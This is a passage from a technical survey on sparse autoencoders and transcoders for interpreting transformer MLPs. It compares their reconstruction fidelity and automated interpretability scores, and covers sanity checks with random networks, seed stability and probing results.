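The current implementation also depends on TopK. Because exactly $k$ latents are active on every token, the small Jacobians all have the same shape, and a GPU can process them in batches. With JumpReLU, the number of active latents differs between tokens, so the Jacobians would vary in size. Farnik and colleagues would like to support other activation functions, partly because TopK can encourage latents that are active very often.

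Each JSAE also covers only one MLP. One layer's output SAE decomposes what that MLP adds to the residual stream, while the next layer's input SAE decomposes a rescaled copy of the whole stream. The two SAEs share no latents, so the links in successive layers don't connect into a path through the model.

Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025), in *SCALAR*, a benchmark for connections between SAEs, took a step towards wider coverage. They extended the Jacobian from the MLP alone to the whole MLP block, which includes the normalization before it and the path by which the residual stream bypasses it. If $n$ is the normalization function and acts on each coordinate separately, the block computes $x + \text{MLP}(n(x))$, and its Jacobian between active latents is

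$$E\,D + E\,W_2\,\text{diag}\big(\varphi'(h)\big)\,W_1\,\text{diag}\big(n'(\hat{x})\big)\,D$$

where $h$ is now the neurons' input after normalization. The second term is the old formula with one more set of slopes. The first comes from the bypass. Its entries are the dot products $e_i \cdot d_j$, which stay the same on every token, like the connections between transcoder latents. If the two dictionaries contain similar directions, the bypass can therefore create strong links that have nothing to do with the MLP.

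The standard normalization, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of all the coordinates and divides by their standard deviation, so each output depends on every input. Fillingham and colleagues judged that the resulting calculation required too much computation, so they fine-tuned their model, a toy transformer with 216,000 parameters, to use DynamicTanh instead, which applies a scaled $\tanh$ to each coordinate separately.

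This may not have been necessary. Leaving aside LayerNorm's learned scale, a small movement $d$ of its input moves its output by

$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\left(d - \bar{d}\,\mathbf{1} - \frac{n \cdot d}{m}\,n\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, $\bar{d}$ the mean of $d$'s coordinates, $\mathbf{1}$ a vector of ones, $n$ the normalized vector and $m$ the number of dimensions. Applying this to each of the $k$ decoder vectors takes a mean and a dot product, with no large matrix for every token. If it works in practice, JSAEs for MLP blocks would not require a change to the model.

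Attention is a bigger obstacle. In an MLP, a token's output latents depend only on its own input latents, but across a whole transformer block they can also depend on the input latents of every earlier token. A 2,048-token passage would then have about 2.1 million small Jacobians instead of 2,048, with over 2 billion entries in total. Fillingham and colleagues state that JSAEs cannot be trained effectively across transformer blocks, and they report JSAE results only for MLPs.

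### Other ways to encourage sparse connections

Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, pursue a similar goal without a Jacobian. They train the latents at each layer of a model to predict the latents at the next, starting at the final layer and working backwards. Each dictionary is frozen before it becomes the target for the one below. The loss rewards latents that make the next layer's latents predictable, but it doesn't directly penalise the number of connections. The method also covers whole layers, including attention, so it can't isolate what the MLP does. It worked on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, which have gated MLPs, because it doesn't need to differentiate the model's layers to define the links.

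Kaneko and colleagues found that connections between adjacent layers were more concentrated with their method than with the others they tested. They warn that this is partly because their loss trains for it, so they rely more on the results of steering the model and switching latents off. The same warning applies to a JSAE's sparse Jacobian, which is also a direct result of its loss.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) stays closer to the MLP by measuring what each latent contributes to individual neurons. It uses a crosscoder, a dictionary whose latents each reconstruct activations at many places in the model at once. Latent $j$ contributes $z_j\,(w_l \cdot d_j)$ to the input of neuron $l$. The researchers penalised every contribution to a neuron except the largest, so that each neuron would respond mainly to one latent on any given token. This penalty depends on how much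 a latent contributes, while the JSAE loss depends on how sensitive the output is to it. In the "there was" example, the input latent has a large derivative but a small contribution, so the JSAE loss would penalise it heavily and the contribution penalty only lightly.

They tested the idea on a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories. Without the penalty, the largest contribution made up 30% of the total at an average neuron. The penalty could raise this to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error. In the second layer, they removed all but the largest contribution at every neuron. With a moderate penalty, the crosscoder kept 63% of the performance of its full reconstruction, compared with 10% without the penalty. The full reconstruction was poor late in the model, though, recovering only 13% of the loss in the last layer.

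## SAEs and transcoders compared on fidelity and interpretability

A transcoder makes circuits easier to trace, but that would not justify using one if it distorted the model more than an SAE does or if its latents were harder to interpret. To check, several teams have trained both tools on the same MLPs, usually with the SAE on the MLP's output $y$. Both tools then estimate the same vector, so researchers can replace $y$ with either estimate and compare the model's losses directly.

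The SAE's task appears easier than the transcoder's. The SAE reconstructs the MLP's output $y$ from a few latents computed from $y$ itself, whereas the transcoder has to predict $y$ from the MLP's input $x$. One would therefore expect the transcoder to be less accurate at the same sparsity.

### Loss at a given sparsity

Dunefsky and colleagues found no such drop in fidelity. They trained several SAEs and transcoders for each of three models (GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B), varying $\lambda$, then patched each one into its model and plotted the model's loss against $L_0$. The SAEs and transcoders had the same number of latents, used the same random seed and were trained on the same text in the same order. On 3.2 million tokens of web text, the transcoders matched or beat the SAEs on all three models, and the gap seemed to widen as the models got larger.

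The comparison favoured transcoders, though. To save compute, Dunefsky and colleagues used one learning rate for both tools, which they chose by testing values on transcoders. They tuned $\lambda$ separately for each tool, but acknowledge that SAEs with better settings might have outperformed transcoders. The concern is reasonable, because when Quirke and colleagues trained both tools on another small model, SmolLM2-135M, they used a peak learning rate of 0.003 for transcoders and 0.005 for SAEs. Dunefsky and colleagues also took no measures against dead latents, which may have hurt one tool more than the other.

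Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, got a similar result on FLUX.1 schnell, a text-to-image transformer that processes image patches and prompt tokens in two streams, each with its own MLPs. At an early, a middle and a late block, they trained SAEs and transcoders for both streams. The tools shared an architecture and training setup, and differed only in whether they estimated $y$ from $y$ itself (SAEs) or from $x$ (transcoders). The transcoders matched or slightly outperformed the SAEs. As before, the shared setup may suit one tool better than the other.

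Paulo and colleagues found the opposite for plain transcoders. They replaced the $L_1$ penalty with TopK and trained on 8 billion tokens, more than a hundred times as many as Dunefsky and colleagues. They trained SAEs, plain transcoders and skip transcoders (transcoders with an added linear path) on Pythia-160M, but only SAEs and skip transcoders on the other models. Each cell of the table gives the values for the SAE, plain transcoder and skip transcoder, in that order.

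| Model | Latents | $k$ | Fuzzing (%) | Detection (%) | Loss increase (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 32 | 74.6 / 85.4 / 86.4 | 70.2 / 78.7 / 80.9 | 1.10 / 1.23 / 0.73 |
| Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 64 | 71.8 / 83.7 / 86.9 | 67.2 / 77.5 / 81.1 | 0.79 / 1.46 / 0.59 |
| Pythia-410M | 65,536 | 32 | 78.4 / – / 89.5 | 72.7 / – / 83.8 | 0.49 / – / 0.43 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 131,072 | 32 | 77.2 / – / 85.7 | 71.7 / – / 79.4 | 1.50 / – / 1.00 |
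| Gemma 2 2B | 131,072 | 32 | 80.5 / – / 84.6 | 75.8 / – / 79.6 | 1.60 / – / 0.53 |

On Pythia-160M, the plain transcoder increased the loss more than the SAE did at both values of $k$. Oddly, the transcoder's loss increase rose from 1.23% to 1.46% when the number of active latents doubled to $k = 64$, so that run may have gone badly. But the transcoder also did slightly worse than the SAE in individual comparisons at layers 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, where it explained 1.6 to 3.2 percentage points less of the variance and raised the loss by 0.1 to 0.3 points more. The two tied at layer 0.

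The skip transcoder increased the loss least on every model. Its linear path adds about 590,000 parameters to the roughly 50 million of a transcoder for Pythia-160M, so the added size can't explain the improvement. An SAE on $y$ can't have such a path, because a linear path from $y$ to $y$ could just copy the vector without using the latents. The skip transcoder's advantage therefore comes from a component that an SAE can't have and that the interpretability scores don't cover. Quirke and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the earlier paper, mostly used skip transcoders because plain ones sometimes reconstruct worse than SAEs.

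The gap on Gemma 2 2B probably overstates the difference between the two methods. The SAEs explained only 17% to 22% of the variance in $y$ at the four layers tested, while the skip transcoders explained 67% to 82%. On Pythia-160M, SAEs trained by the same team explained at least 76%. Since SAEs receive $y$ as input, the low scores on Gemma probably mean that the SAEs were badly trained or that a few unusually large coordinates dominate the measurement.

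It is hard to say why the results for plain transcoders disagree, because the studies differ in sparsity rule, amount of training and learning rate, and none of them varied these one at a time. But the differences are small. Excluding the odd run at $k = 64$, a plain transcoder raises the loss by at most a few tenths of a percentage point more than an SAE on $y$ does, and in some studies it raises it no more than the SAE. That is a good result for the transcoder, since its task looks much harder.

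### Automated interpretability scores

Plain transcoders have a much clearer lead over SAEs in interpretability. On Pythia-160M, they scored 11 to 12 points higher in fuzzing and 8 to 10 points higher in detection. The skip transcoder's linear path added at most another four points, so most of the improvement came from replacing the SAE with a transcoder. Simulation scores showed the same pattern, though Paulo and colleagues computed them for only 50 latents per tool because the method is expensive. With $k = 32$, the correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.28 for the SAE, 0.46 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the skip transcoder.

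Llama 3.1 70B wrote an explanation of each latent from 40 passages of 32 tokens, four from each of ten bands of activation strength. It then used the explanation to classify 100 new passages, half of which activated the latent. Averages over the roughly 500 latents tested per tool are fairly stable, and both tools used the same pipeline, so a difference of ten points is unlikely to be noise. On Gemma 2 2B, the advantage was only about four points.

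Drawing passages from every band matters because SAE latents often have a clear meaning only when they are strongly active. Explanations of SAE latents became less accurate as activations got weaker. Accuracy fell more slowly for transcoders, whose explanations also led to fewer false alarms. Transcoders still have the same problem to some extent. Quirke and colleagues describe a skip-transcoder latent that is active inside Python function documentation in its top seven bands and in many kinds of unrelated text in the lower bands.

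These scores are plain averages over latents, and a different weighting can change the ranking. Quirke and colleagues compared ordinary skip transcoders with binary ones, whose latents can only be on or off. The binary ones scored as well or better when all latents counted equally, but often worse when latents were weighted by how often they were active. The binary transcoders had a few latents that were active extremely often, one of them on more than half of all tokens, and these tended to be hard to explain. A plain average gives such a latent the same weight as one that is active once in a million tokens, even though anyone using the dictionary would see it far more often.

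The published averages are not enough to determine how weighting by frequency would affect the comparison between SAEs and transcoders. Paulo and colleagues found that the two have broadly similar distributions of activation frequency, though transcoders have slightly fewer latents that activate very often. If frequent latents are as hard to explain here as in the binary case, weighting would widen the transcoders' lead.

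### Sparse probing and absorption

Paulo and colleagues also used tests from SAEBench, a public benchmark for SAEs. Sparse probing measures how well a classifier can recognise a property of a text, such as its sentiment or language, from a few latents. The absorption test measures how often specific latents absorb general latents for a word's first letter. The table gives the Pythia-160M results, again in the order SAE, transcoder, skip transcoder. Higher probing scores and lower absorption scores are better.

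| Layer | Sparse probing | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.9 / 66.1 / 69.3 | 95.5 / 54.1 / 60.3 |
| 2 | 59.8 / 67.0 / 66.0 | 14.5 / 47.4 / 33.5 |
| 4 | 67.7 / 67.3 / 69.4 | 19.3 / 62.2 / 40.5 |
| 6 | 65.9 / 69.5 / 69.9 | 8.2 / 15.6 / 31.3 |
| 8 | 68.3 / 67.4 / 71.6 | 18.1 / 82.9 / 45.1 |
| 10 | 69.0 / 71.0 / 73.7 | 36.4 / 30.5 / 33.9 |

The average probing scores are 67.1 for the SAEs, 68.1 for the transcoders and 70.0 for the skip transcoders. Paulo and colleagues were surprised that transcoders did so well, because training doesn't require them to keep information that the MLP doesn't use. They describe the three as similar overall, with skip transcoders slightly ahead in later layers. That matches the results for Pythia-160M, but in Gemma 2 2B the SAEs were ahead by one to four points at layers 10, 14 and 18. In Llama 3.2 1B the lead changed from layer to layer.

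Absorption varies widely between layers, and neither SAEs nor transcoders consistently have less of it. On Pythia-160M, both kinds of transcoder had more absorption than the SAE at layers 2 to 8 and less at layers 0 and 10. On Llama 3.2 1B, the SAE scored 80.7 and the skip transcoder 4.7 at layer 0, but at layer 14 the SAE scored 0.1 and the skip transcoder 52.0. Many of the error margins are around 20 points. Paulo and colleagues conclude that the tools behave similarly, and these results give no evidence that switching to a transcoder reduces absorption. There is little reason to expect it to, since the pressure for sparsity that causes absorption is the same in both.

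They could not use SAEBench's tests for unlearning and for erasing a concept. Those tests assume that the latents contain all the information at a point in the residual stream, but a transcoder's latents describe only what one MLP contributes. This leaves open whether transcoders are as useful as SAEs for changing what a model does.

### A model with known features

The studies above can't check whether either tool finds the model's real features, because nobody knows what those are. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small language model in which the answer is known, or nearly so. It has five layers and a residual stream of 256 dimensions, and it learned from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons but keeps only the eight most active on each token:

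$$y = V_{\text{out}}\,\text{TopK}\big(\text{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}\,x)\big)$$

The output is therefore a sum of at most eight columns of $V_{\text{out}}$, one for each active neuron. With so many neurons and so few active at once, each neuron can specialise. Given a description of a neuron, GPT-4o-mini predicted whether it was active with an average accuracy of 87% over 100 neurons. The accuracy was 61% for a model with ordinary MLPs and the same loss, and guessing would give 50%. One neuron responds to the lesson at the end of a story, and another responds to loud noises. It seems reasonable to treat these neurons as the features that a dictionary should recover.

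Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE on $y$ and a transcoder for the third of the five layers. Both had 8,192 latents and $k = 8$, the same as the MLP. The transcoder's normalised squared error was 0.01, compared with 0.038 for the SAE.

To measure how well each tool had recovered the neurons, they took each neuron's output vector, found the most similar decoder vector in the dictionary, and averaged the cosine similarity over all the neurons:

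$$\frac{1}{8192}\sum_{i} \max_j \cos(v_i, d_j)$$

Here $v_i$ is the output vector of neuron $i$ and $d_j$ is the decoder vector of latent $j$. A perfect copy of the MLP would score 1, and random directions in 256 dimensions would score about 0.24. The transcoder scored 0.709 and the SAE 0.465, so the angle between a neuron's output vector and its best match was typically about 45 degrees for the transcoder and 62 degrees for the SAE. The transcoder's encoder vectors matched the neurons' input vectors less well, scoring 0.564.

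One objection to this test is that the MLP has the same form as a TopK transcoder, so the transcoder could reproduce the layer almost without error by copying $V_{\text{in}}$ and $V_{\text{out}}$. It could not do this for an ordinary MLP, which has hundreds or thousands of neurons active at once. This may be why the transcoder's error was so much lower than the SAE's here, whereas on Pythia-160M plain transcoders explained slightly less of the variance than SAEs.

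Korznikov and colleagues reply that the test suits the SAE equally well. SAEs rely on the assumption that a vector is a sum of a few directions from a fixed dictionary, which is exactly true in this test. The dictionary also has one entry for each neuron, so the SAE could use the neurons' output vectors as its decoder vectors.

This answers the objection for the decoder but not for the encoder. The SAE has to infer from $y$ which eight neurons were active, using one linear reading per latent. As in the pentagon example, two active features can add up to the direction of a third that is absent, and the sum alone doesn't determine which were active. Exact coincidences are rare in 256 dimensions, but partial overlaps are common. Suppose that the 8,192 directions are random, that each latent's encoder vector equals its decoder vector, and that eight neurons are active at strength 1. By a rough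 calculation, the strongest reading on an inactive latent is then about 0.67, so a neuron active at half the strength of the others would often be ranked below an inactive latent. A trained encoder may do better, but it still faces a problem that the transcoder avoids by reading the same vector as the neurons.

Korznikov and colleagues also repeated the experiment with settings that no longer match the MLP's rule exactly. They tried $k = 4$, $k = 16$, a Matryoshka loss, and BatchTopK, which keeps the largest latents across a whole batch, so the number kept varies between tokens. Each entry is an average over three random seeds.

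| Setting | Error, transcoder | Error, SAE | Match, transcoder | Match, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, $k = 8$ | 0.009 | 0.036 | 0.709 | 0.464 |
| TopK, $k = 4$ | 0.024 | 0.068 | 0.661 | 0.378 |
| TopK, $k = 16$ | 0.007 | 0.025 | 0.720 | 0.469 |
| BatchTopK, $k = 8$ | 0.010 | 0.045 | 0.701 | 0.411 |
| Matryoshka, $k = 8$ | 0.036 | 0.053 | 0.559 | 0.365 |

The transcoder did better every time, and it always matched the true output vectors at least 1.5 times as well. So the result doesn't depend on the transcoder having exactly the right $k$ or the right rule for choosing latents. But all of these transcoders compute one linear function of $x$ per latent, keep the largest values, and add one output vector for each, which is also how the MLP works. A stronger check would use a model with known features and a different form of MLP, such as a gated one.

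Even in these favourable conditions, the transcoder reached an error of 1% with decoder vectors that were typically 45 degrees from the nearest true direction. The angle measure is also lenient, because one latent can be the best match for several neurons. A dictionary can therefore reconstruct very accurately without having found the right directions, even when a perfect solution exists.

### Reading $x$ or reading $y$

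The last experiment also raises a problem for the interpretability scores. Fuzzing, detection and simulation depend only on when a latent is active, which its encoder determines. An output SAE's encoder takes $y$ as input, while a transcoder's takes $x$. Transcoder latents may score higher because the transcoder has learned what the MLP does, or because $x$ is easier to interpret than $y$.

We might expect latents computed from $x$ to be easier to interpret than latents computed from $y$. Suppose an MLP promotes years as the next token in two unrelated situations, after a surname in an academic citation and after the words "born in", and writes the same vector $d$ both times. A transcoder can have two latents with different encoder vectors and the same decoder vector $d$, each with a simple description. An SAE on $y$ receives only $d$ and cannot separate the two cases, so one latent is active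 in both. Someone who reads the passages that activate this latent will find them mixed, although "a year comes next" describes its effect well. An SAE on $x$ could separate the two situations as easily as the transcoder does, without learning anything about the MLP.

That third tool is what one needs to tell the two explanations apart:

| Tool | Reads | Reconstructs |
|---|---|---|
| SAE on the output | $y$ | $y$ |
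| Transcoder | $x$ | $y$ |
| SAE on the input | $x$ | $x$ |

If $S$ is the average interpretability score of a tool, the gap between the transcoder and the output SAE splits into two parts:

$$S_{\text{TC}} - S_{\text{SAE on } y} = \big(S_{\text{TC}} - S_{\text{SAE on } x}\big) + \big(S_{\text{SAE on } x} - S_{\text{SAE on } y}\big)$$

In the first bracket, both tools take $x$ as input, so any difference comes from the training objective. The second bracket is the gain from applying an ordinary SAE to the input instead of the output. Paulo and colleagues measured only the left-hand side.

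Dunefsky and colleagues compared a transcoder for layer 15 of Pythia-410M with an SAE trained on the same MLP's input, so that both encoders would read the same vector. The two were well matched, since the transcoder averaged 44 active latents and gave a loss of 3.35 when patched in, while the SAE averaged 48 and gave a loss of 3.36. The researchers took 50 random latents from each, shuffled them, and judged from the passages with the strongest activations whether each latent had a recognisable pattern. They didn't learn which tool any latent came from until they had judged all 100.

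They rated 41 of the transcoder's latents as interpretable, 8 as possibly interpretable and 1 as uninterpretable, compared with 38, 8 and 4 for the SAE. With 50 latents in each sample, the difference between 41 and 38 is 6 percentage points, and the 95% margin of error is about 16 points. The result is compatible with the objective having a fairly large effect or none. If it has none, the whole gap that Paulo and colleagues found would come from the site. The 6 points can't be subtracted from the 11-point gap in fuzzing that Paulo and colleagues found on the same model, because one number is a share of latents that a person could interpret and the other is the accuracy of a language model's guesses. Paulo and colleagues' dictionaries also used a different sparsity rule and much more training.

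A second count from the blind rating suggests that the objective does change what kind of latents are learned. Sixteen of the SAE's interpretable latents appeared to respond to one or two particular tokens regardless of context, compared with six of the transcoder's. That leaves 22 interpretable latents that depend on context for the SAE and 35 for the transcoder, a difference well outside the margin of error. This makes sense if the residual stream still carries each token's identity at layer 15, because an SAE on $x$, unlike a transcoder, has to reconstruct that information even if the MLP doesn't use it. The evidence is tentative because it comes from one pair of dictionaries and 100 latents.

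Latents for single tokens are also the easiest to explain. An SAE on the input might get high automated scores partly because many of its latents are trivial, and in that case a tie would hide a real advantage for the transcoder. Future comparisons should report these latents separately. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) reports that many transcoder latents closely match single MLP neurons. This could also explain any benefit from the transcoder's objective, but would make that benefit less impressive.

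The near-tie in loss is also with an SAE on the MLP's input, which differs from a tie with an SAE on $y$. When the SAE's reconstruction replaces the MLP's input, the real MLP still does all the computation. The transcoder has to do that computation itself, so reaching almost the same loss is harder.

The later comparisons don't hold the site fixed. Mazur and colleagues and Korznikov and colleagues both put their SAEs on the MLP's output, as Paulo and colleagues did. The largest released collections, *Llama Scope* and Gemma Scope 2, don't allow a controlled comparison either, because neither includes SAEs on the MLP input. *Llama Scope* would otherwise suit one, since He, Shu and colleagues (2024) used the same training recipe for SAEs and transcoders at all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, but its SAEs cover only the residual stream after each block, the attention output and the MLP output.

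The missing experiment, which would take fairly little compute, is to add an SAE on $x$ to the comparison by Paulo and colleagues, with the same number of latents, the same $k$ and the same training text, and score several hundred latents from each tool. If the input SAE scored as high as the transcoder, a researcher who only wants a readable description of what reaches the MLP would have no reason to prefer a transcoder. Someone choosing between a transcoder and an SAE on $y$ doesn't need this result, because the transcoder's latents are easier to explain whatever the cause.

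## Whether a high score shows that a latent belongs to the model

A latent can be easy to describe, score well in fuzzing and detection, and help lower the FVU even if no later layer of the model responds to its direction. To find out how much we can learn about the model from these scores, researchers have computed them for networks that have learned nothing, for SAEs with random parts, and for pairs of SAEs that should be identical.

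### Models with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used five versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model
- a model with Gaussian noise in place of every weight matrix, with the same mean and variance as the original
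- the same, but with the trained token embeddings left in place
- the model as it was before its first training step
- a control, which was the trained model with fresh noise in place of a token's embedding every time the token occurred

For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B explained 100 randomly chosen latents and scored the explanations by fuzzing. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random models overlapped, while the control was near chance. The gap between trained and random models was wider in the smallest models. Measures of reconstruction were also broadly similar for trained and random models. The results were similar with more training data on Pythia-70M and 410M, and with larger or smaller dictionaries on Pythia-160M.

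It may seem odd that a random network has interpretable latents, but a random matrix preserves sparse structure. If an input is a sum of a few directions, $x = \sum_i z_i d_i$, then

$$Wx = \sum_i z_i\,(W d_i)$$

The directions have changed, but the same features are present at the same strengths, so an SAE can find them again. Real layers are nonlinear. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found signs that a random MLP may make its input sparser, but they did not determine how much each effect contributes.

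The simplest features that remain without training are the tokens themselves. In an untrained Pythia-6.9B, one latent in layer 12 was active on "trainers" in passages about a tennis club, training simulators and Asics shoes. The explanation "the word 'trainers'" would score very well in fuzzing, although the network has learned nothing about any of these meanings. The control removes such latents because it gives each occurrence of a word a different vector.

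In the trained models, however, a latent's activation was spread over a wider range of tokens in deeper layers, whereas in the random models most latents stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Only the trained Pythia-6.9B had latents that were active on many different tokens and still had accurate explanations. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score is not enough to show that an SAE has found learned computation, and they recommend random models as a routine baseline. Because of these differences, they don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in a trained model than in a random one.

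### Good reconstruction from the wrong directions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether good reconstruction means that an SAE has found the right features. They built artificial 100-dimensional vectors from 3,200 random feature directions, with about 20 active at a time. Their SAEs had 3,200 latents and an $L_0$ of 20, so a perfect match was possible.

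When all the features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of them. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

Some features in real text are far rarer than others, so the researchers also varied how often each feature appeared, from about one vector in 16 to one in 300,000. All four kinds of SAE then explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

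The frequencies help explain how an SAE can miss so many features and still reconstruct well. With this distribution, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all activations. If the 43% of features that TopK found were also the most common, they accounted for nearly 99%. Such an SAE might describe typical text well enough, but it would be poor for finding rare features.

The true features of real activations are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues deliberately weakened SAEs and measured how much their scores fell. They worked mainly on the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents and an $L_0$ of 160. The table gives the results for BatchTopK.

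| SAE | Variance explained | Probing with 1 latent | Probing with 5 latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Decoder vectors kept near random starting points | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Decoder vectors random and fixed | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Encoder vectors random and fixed | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

In the causal editing test, the experimenter copies some latents from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A good edit changes the model's answer for Paris's country to Japan but leaves its answer for the language as French. A learned mask determines which latents to copy, so a useful combination may exist even if none of its latents means anything alone.

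Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they describe the handicapped SAEs as matching the trained one. Across two models, three layers and two kinds of SAE, the trained version explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. It also did significantly better at probing with one latent in 21 of 30 comparisons and at causal editing in 20 of 30.

The SAE with nearly random decoder vectors can also partly align those vectors with features. Each vector must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point $r$. If $f$ is a feature direction perpendicular to $r$, then $0.8\,r + 0.6\,f$ meets this requirement and has a similarity of 0.6 with the feature. That is a strong match, since two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02.

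The nearly random SAE scored 0.88 for interpretability and the trained one 0.90, but this score depends only on the encoder, and the nearly random SAE's encoder was still trained. The SAE with a random encoder is a better test, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7. The probing result is more troubling, because a single latent with a random encoder vector reached 0.64, where guessing gives 0.5 and the trained SAE got 0.72. With over 70,000 latents to choose from, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

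### Different seeds, different latents

If latents were the model's own features, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, using the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160M. They trained two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and changed only the random seed that sets the starting weights.

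Latents have no natural order, so latent 5 in one SAE may correspond to latent 20,000 in the other. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm to pair them, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it separately on the encoder and decoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared only if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

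By this definition the SAEs shared 42% of their latents. When Paulo and Belrose trained seven more, about 35% of the latents in an average SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The overlap depended on several choices:

- Larger dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of their latents. For an MLP in Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 latents shared only 30%.
- A larger $k$ reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it.
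- ReLU and gated SAEs with an $L_1$ penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs. Earlier studies had found overlaps above 90% in GPT-2, using smaller ReLU dictionaries.

TopK reconstructs better than ReLU at the same sparsity, so the more accurate design is also the less repeatable one.

Shared latents had better explanations on average, but many unshared ones also scored well. In one SAE, a latent for abbreviated country names in United States Supreme Court citations had a detection score of 0.87. Its partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and seemed to respond to characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations but should not be treated as a complete list of the features a model uses.

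Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer a partial defence in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in a separately trained SAE, across several models, layers and kinds of SAE. Most of the SAEs' ability to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions came from the stable latents. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text.

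Some instability may also come from treating a feature as a single direction. Suppose a model represents the day of the week as a point on a circle. One SAE could cover the circle with latents at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with latents at 60, 180 and 300. The nearest latents are 60 degrees apart, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so Paulo and Belrose's method would count none of them as shared, although both SAEs have found the same plane. In such cases, only the plane belongs to the model. Gerasimov and colleagues demonstrated this kind of failure on synthetic data, where SAEs found the right low-dimensional spaces but divided them differently with each seed.

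### Classification with latents

Another way to judge latents is to test whether they make a practical task easier. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as deciding whether a headline came from a front page. They trained probes on the activations of Gemma 2 9B at the last token of each text. An SAE computes its latents from the activation, so they contain no information that the activation lacks. But if latents stand for real concepts, a probe that uses a few of them might need fewer training examples and be less affected by misleading data.

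For each SAE probe, the researchers chose the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes, then fitted a logistic regression to those latents. The baselines were logistic regression on the raw activation and four other standard classifiers.

Someone who tries enough SAEs will sometimes beat the other methods by luck, so the researchers also considered a practitioner who tries every method, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and then uses it on new data. With plenty of balanced data, this practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and those choices slightly lowered average performance on the test data. SAE probes also gave no average improvement when there were few training examples or one class was rare.

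When the training data contain wrong labels, the validation data are unreliable too, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe did no better. On eight tasks where the test texts were of a different kind from the training texts, SAE probes often generalised worse.

One of these tasks was to recognise the phrase "living room" after a change of language. Among the eight latents most associated with the phrase, one responded to mentions of living rooms and another to objects in scientific experiments. Keeping only the latent whose explanation fitted best improved performance. Readable explanations helped here, but the SAE probe had originally used irrelevant latents. SAEs also seemed useful for finding mislabelled data, but Kantamneni and colleagues then got similar results with simple baselines.

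These results count against SAEs as classifiers, but they are weaker evidence about what the model uses. A person chose the 113 concepts, and the model may not represent each of them with a few latents. A good probing score is also weak evidence, because a probe can work very well with a unit that doesn't represent the concept. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoders with MLP neurons on the same 113 tasks, and the neurons matched or beat all eight transcoders. They then used probes to detect 1,500 two-word phrases. The neurons' mean score was 0.988, where chance is 0.5, but the text that most strongly activated the chosen neuron almost never contained the phrase. With transcoder latents, the most strongly activating text contained the phrase for 76% of the phrases.

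### Fuzzing scores and the connections in a JSAE

Farnik and colleagues report that JSAE latents have fuzzing scores "very similar" to those of ordinary SAEs. They tested every odd-numbered layer of Pythia-410M and every layer of Pythia-70M. This result is useful because the Jacobian penalty could have made the links sparse by giving the latents more complicated meanings. If it did, the change was too small to lower the scores.

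But fuzzing scores don't measure the links between input and output latents, because each score depends only on when a single latent is active. If someone listed which input latents affect which output latents and then shuffled the pairings at random, the account of the MLP would be wrong, but every latent would still be active on the same tokens and have the same fuzzing score. In Farnik and colleagues' comparison, the two kinds of SAE likewise had nearly equal scores despite having very different Jacobians.

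A suitable test would score an explanation of the link itself. For example, a language model could use descriptions of both latents and their relation to predict which new passages give a large Jacobian entry, or how switching off the input latent affects the output latent.

### Ablation and steering

Changing a latent and observing the output tests more directly whether the model uses that latent. A random network can't meaningfully pass this test, because its predictions are very poor either way. Marks and colleagues, for example, improved a classifier by removing latents. Kantamneni and colleagues also mention a study in which switching off SAE latents was more effective than the baselines at stopping a model from writing regular expressions when there were few labelled examples. They point out that each such success concerns a single case.

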